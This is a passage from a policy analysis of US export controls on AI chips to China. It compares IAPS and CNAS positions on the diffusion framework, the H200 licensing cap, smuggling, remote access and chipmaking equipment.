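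In the memo, Delaney compares a joint slowdown with an American race by multiplying each option's chance of solving alignment by the value of the future that would follow. The slowdown allows more time to solve alignment but leads to a future shared with China, whereas the race leads to one that the United States dominates. Delaney gives no figures for this comparison and thinks reasonable people can disagree greatly about it. As an illustration, if the slowdown raised the chance of solving alignment from 50% to 80%, it would be the better choice if the shared future were worth more than 62.5% as much as the American one, leaving aside the risk that sabotage leads to nuclear war on the way.

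## Where IAPS and CNAS researchers stand on diffusion, H200 sales and enforcement

Delaney's articles on competition with China take no position on H200 sales, smuggling, remote access or chipmaking equipment. He leaves these details to others, though they partly determine how far ahead the United States stays.

Other researchers at IAPS have taken positions on all of these questions and on the diffusion framework, sometimes in joint work with CNAS. IAPS submitted its comment on the diffusion framework in its own name, and its web pages for the H200 memo and the brief on remote access list no authors. Its work on smuggling and verification lists authors including Erich Grunewald and Bruna Avellar, but not Delaney.

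### Which countries can buy American chips

BIS's diffusion framework introduced a worldwide licence requirement for advanced chips and for the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, according to *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, a summary by the law firm Perkins Coie. Buyers in the top tier, the United States and 18 allies, faced few limits. Most other countries had caps on their imports, and sales to China and other countries under a US arms embargo remained almost entirely banned.

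IAPS wanted a strong but simpler replacement. In its *Comment on the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Framework*, IAPS argued that controlling compute was the most promising way to steer AI power towards the United States and its allies. It recommended that BIS distribute American chips worldwide in a way that preserves the US lead. Importing countries, including allies, would have to uphold US export controls or accept strict limits on what they could buy. IAPS also wanted better security for important models stored abroad, because stolen weights could give an adversary a "compute shortcut".

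This last request is very close to what Covino and Delaney asked for and relies on the same argument about theft. The rest goes further than anything in Delaney's articles, which do not discuss whether an ally should lose access to chips for failing to police them.

IAPS argued that the controls were working, citing Epoch AI's finding that only three of the 29 models trained at the scale of GPT-4 by January 2025 were Chinese. The finding is consistent with a chip shortage, but American companies were also spending more. IAPS conceded that enforcement had failed repeatedly. Despite the sanctions, TSMC had reportedly made enough dies, the pieces of silicon that contain a chip's circuits, for Huawei to build a million Ascend 910C chips.

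CNAS researchers have put more weight on selling to friendly countries. Janet Egan and three colleagues called the American AI Exports Program, which promotes sales of American AI technology abroad, "ambitious and essential". In CNAS's *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026), Egan and James Sanders warn that if China gets enough chips, it could start exporting its own AI infrastructure and tie other countries to Chinese technology. CNAS's emphasis on exports is compatible with IAPS's position, since the United States could sell chips to Malaysia and still insist on checking where they go.

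American companies objected to the framework's breadth. In *Export Control Diffusion Confusion* (2025), Oracle called it "wildly overbroad" and argued that the United States had led every generation of computing because it regulated lightly. Oracle sells cloud computing worldwide, so it had a commercial interest, but US allies also protested, and IAPS accepted that broad or complex rules could stifle legitimate trade and strain relations with partners.

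The November 2026 rule partly meets this objection, because BIS chose five countries for their risk of diversion instead of requiring licences everywhere. But the rule removed the framework's controls on model weights without a direct replacement. To restrict particular models in 2026, the government used another power. IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* describes a letter in which the Commerce Secretary told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models to foreign nationals anywhere. The letter relied on rules about military and intelligence users and set no technical threshold for other models. It also did not protect weights against theft, which is Delaney's main concern.

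### Selling the H200 to China

In BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), the bureau replaced the presumption of denial for the H200 and similar chips with case-by-case review. A chip qualifies if its total processing performance is below 21,000, its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes a second, and American customers could already buy it when the rule came out. The exporter has to certify that:

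- its total shipments of that chip to China and Macau will not exceed 50% of its shipments to customers in the United States
- the sale will not delay American orders or use factory capacity that American customers need
- the buyer will screen its own customers, so that prohibited users cannot rent the chips
- an independent laboratory in the United States will check each shipment, if only by testing a sample

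The laboratory test also lets the government collect its fee. Nvidia's chips are made in Taiwan, so they have to enter the United States for testing before they go to China, and President Trump imposed a 25% tariff on them when they enter.

Under the 50% cap, Egan and Sanders estimated that China could buy the equivalent of almost 900,000 H200s. They got there in four steps:

1. Nvidia had sold about 4.3 million chips of the Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200, by the end of 2025. About two million of them were probably H200s.
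2. The United States has about 85% of the world's compute outside China. If American customers bought the same share of H200s, they bought 1.7 million.
3. Half of that is 850,000.
4. AMD's MI325X, the other chip covered by both the rule and the tariff, adds the equivalent of about 40,000.

The least certain parts are the number of H200s among the Hopper chips and the American share. Exporters have to give BIS the actual number when they apply, so the true cap could be higher or lower.

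IAPS's *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s* takes the 900,000 figure from CNAS, so the two organisations' estimates are not independent. IAPS expected the cap to rise at first by about 150,000 chips a quarter as American customers bought more, whereas CNAS's Egan and Sanders thought it would barely change because those customers had already switched to newer chips.

Either way, the cap is large compared with what China can make. Egan and Sanders averaged two forecasts of Chinese production in 2026 to get the equivalent of 390,000 H200s, so the cap would equal 2.3 years of output. IAPS used a range of 227,400 to 606,400 Hopper chips a year from the Institute for Progress, another think tank. On those figures, 900,000 chips would equal 1.5 to 4 years of output, so IAPS's "about 2 years" is a fair summary.

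IAPS also calculated that the fee could raise at most $6.75 billion, which would be about 0.13% of annual federal tax revenue. That total implies a price of $30,000 a chip, with a 25% fee of $7,500 on each of 900,000 chips. IAPS exaggerates when it writes that BIS is "essentially giving China millions" of chips. Even if the cap rose by 150,000 every quarter, it would take nearly two years to reach two million, and IAPS expected the growth to level off.

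More importantly, sales can fall below the cap, and for at least the first few months Beijing restricted the trade more than Washington did. Egan and Sanders reported in January 2026 that Chinese customs officials were telling agents that H200s could not enter the country, and that Beijing was telling companies to buy them only when necessary. In April, Lutnick told the Senate that China had not bought any of the newly permitted chips.

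Both organisations doubt that the conditions would hold if sales rose sharply. Egan and Sanders point to Sophgo, which Huawei probably used as a front to get nearly three million chips from TSMC. They also think it is unrealistic to expect a company like Alibaba to report customers to the United States against the wishes of the Chinese Communist Party. IAPS adds that nobody can switch off an H200 remotely once it is in China. BIS could threaten to refuse future licences, but a buyer that has already received several hundred thousand chips might not need any more.

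Supporters of the sales argue that tighter controls push China to become self-reliant, while sales keep it dependent on American technology. In Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, Reva Goujon and Ben Reynolds attribute this view to Nvidia's former chief executive, Jensen Huang, among others. It would be a good reason to sell if the sales kept Chinese companies on American chips. IST concluded that the H200 policy would not do this, though the chips would help Chinese companies train leading models in the short term. Beijing's reluctance to let the chips in suggests that it also sees the danger of dependence.

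Egan and Sanders concede that the US lead will still grow if American compute keeps tripling each year and the number of chips sold to China stays fixed. They worry more about the precedent these sales set, because chipmakers will use it to argue for selling the newer and much stronger Blackwell chips.

Egan and Sanders judge the policy by how much of the American lead it preserves. They do not consider whether some sales might make China feel safer, a question Delaney's deterrence memo suggests, since a wider gap gives China more to fear.

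### Smuggled and rented chips

In *AI chip smuggling into China*, written for IAPS, Grunewald and Aird (2023) examined possible smuggling routes, quantities and countermeasures. In a 2025 CNAS report, Grunewald and Tim Fist extrapolated from known cases to estimate that smuggled chips made up between 1% and 40% of the training compute China acquired in 2024, with a median of 10%. For the compute used to run finished models, their range was 1% to 30%, with a median of 6%.

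These ranges are too wide to say how large an effect better enforcement would have. Stopping all smuggling in 2024 would have cut China's new training compute by a tenth at the median estimate and by two-fifths at the top of the range. The larger cut would have been a serious setback.

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar, 2026) describes checks that the government or companies could introduce within about a year. The most promising check for finding smuggled chips measures how long a chip takes to respond to a trusted server. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that responds within 10 milliseconds cannot be more than 1,000 kilometres from the server. This costs much less than sending inspectors to every data centre, and an odd result could prompt a visit. But it is of little use while chips are in transit or in a warehouse,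 when smugglers may find them easiest to divert.

Avellar also recommends searching company records for hidden owners and checking that a buyer's stated purpose fits its business. Because BIS has a small budget and outdated technology, exporters or independent auditors would do much of the work. Egan and Sanders also support location checks, and Congress has considered requiring them in the Chip Security Act.

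Avellar suggests that the same methods could later help countries verify an international agreement on AI. This is the closest the work comes to Delaney's call for research on verification. Location checks would help find American chips in undeclared data centres, which Delaney and Wildeford worried about, but not Chinese chips without the same feature. They also wouldn't show what any chip was computing.

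Location checks also don't stop Chinese companies from renting chips abroad, because those chips are where they are supposed to be. In its brief on remote access, IAPS cites reports that China may be renting the equivalent of 670,000 H100s, which would increase its compute by about 60% in 2026. This implies that China had about 1.1 million H100-equivalents of its own. An H200 has about the same processing performance as an H100, so the full 900,000 H200s would add roughly 80%. If the reports are right, renting has given China about three-quarters as much compute as the H200 policy could, without the licences and fee that H200 sales require.

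BIS's old view was that renting out compute is not an export, so its November rule controls the chips instead of the rental. Morrison Foerster notes that the licence requirement also covers later transfers and changes of use. A data centre that buys chips for a Brazilian customer therefore needs a licence to give a Chinese customer access to them.

The threshold looks strict as written. To keep renting 670,000 H100s in unlinked blocks of 760, Chinese companies would need nearly 900 data centres, and the scattered blocks would be much less useful for training a large model. But enforcement depends on whether suppliers know who their customers are and whether BIS can tell when supposedly separate sites work together.

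IAPS called for an outright ban on remote access to controlled chips, and it wants Congress to give BIS clear authority over cloud services. A Senate bill would cover companies that rent out the machines themselves, but IAPS wants it to also cover services that manage the machines and let a customer train a model on them. The House has passed a broader version that appears to cover finished software too, which could let BIS control access to American AI models. IAPS does not oppose this but wants Congress to set careful limits.

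The Megaspeed case suggests a weakness in proposals that focus on better tools and more staff, which will not help much if senior officials do not want to act on a suspected violation. Rhodium Group describes reports that the Commerce Department paused its investigation of the company after Nvidia's general counsel contacted BIS, and delayed restrictions on it for months. Trump suggested that Lutnick might have waited to avoid a "blow up" with China, according to the Associated Press. BIS added Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian entities to the Entity List on 23 November. In its announcement of the remote-access rule, BIS wrote that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it.

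### Chipmaking equipment

Even perfect enforcement of the chip rules would leave China free to make more chips itself. Goujon and Reynolds estimate the effect of this by comparing the compute installed in the United States with all the compute available to Chinese companies. The table gives the ratios they project for 2030.

| US policy | Chinese chip production grows slowly | Chinese chip production grows quickly |
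|---|---|---|
| Chinese companies rent compute through large American cloud providers | 5 to 1 | 3 to 1 |
| Strict enforcement against smuggling and remote access, and no H200 licences | 17 to 1 | 5 to 1 |

Strict enforcement gives the United States a larger advantage than the looser policy whether Chinese production grows quickly or slowly. But the advantage under strict enforcement with fast Chinese growth is no larger than under the looser policy with slow growth. These scenarios rest on uncertain forecasts, but they give a good reason to care about chipmaking equipment, because the machines China can buy will help determine how quickly its production grows.

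IAPS wants the United States to work with its allies to tighten their controls on chipmaking equipment. In testimony to the House Foreign Affairs Committee, Chris McGuire (2025) of the Council on Foreign Relations called advanced chips America's largest single advantage over China in AI, and estimated that the best American chips were five times better than the best Chinese ones. China spent $385 billion on imported semiconductors in 2024, more than it spent on oil. McGuire also said that the Trump administration's AI Action Plan had called for closing loopholes in the equipment controls.

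CNAS researchers share this concern. In *The Export Control Loophole Fueling China's Chip Production*, CNAS's Michelle Nie, Autumn Dorsey and Janet Egan discuss a Reuters report that China had apparently built a prototype machine for extreme ultraviolet lithography, the process that prints the finest patterns on advanced chips. A prototype is still far from mass-producing good chips, but if China develops reliable machines of its own, controls on foreign ones will matter much less.

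Equipment controls depend on the Dutch and Japanese governments, so one Senate bill would compel them to match American restrictions on sales to Chinese chipmakers. This might align their restrictions with America's faster than negotiation would, but it could damage the cooperation that enforcement depends on. Wessner (2026) argues in *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition* that export controls can delay China but cannot secure lasting American leadership, and recommends combining targeted restrictions with steady investment in American innovation.

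### Whether chip controls are enough

Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) rejects the idea that chips are a permanent chokepoint, arguing that developers adapt their algorithms to use less compute, enforcement has gaps, and the grey market is growing faster than authorities can contain it. It recommends several layers of control, including limits on compute for training powerful AI and on access to models in use.

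Two of these reasons are about enforcement, and IAPS and CNAS researchers can reply that they call for better enforcement. Goujon and Reynolds estimate that strict enforcement, including an end to H200 licences, would increase the American advantage in compute in 2027 from 6:1 to 12:1. Chinese chipmakers are also still constrained. Feith told the Senate that Huawei's latest chip, the Ascend 950PR, was still weaker than Nvidia's H100 from 2022.

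The point about algorithms is harder to answer. American developers can use efficient methods too, and they have more chips to use them on, but Chinese models are only months behind even though Chinese developers have far less compute.

Still, a well-timed delay could be enough. Goujon and Reynolds think the central disagreement is about what happens when AI systems can build their successors without human help. If the first country to reach that point gains a decisive lead, a delay of a few months could matter enormously. If the effects arrive gradually, China will have time to catch up and the controls will be harder to justify. Delaney takes the first possibility seriously in his deterrence memo. This gives him a reason to value even temporary controls, but also to expect China to react most strongly when the controls matter most.
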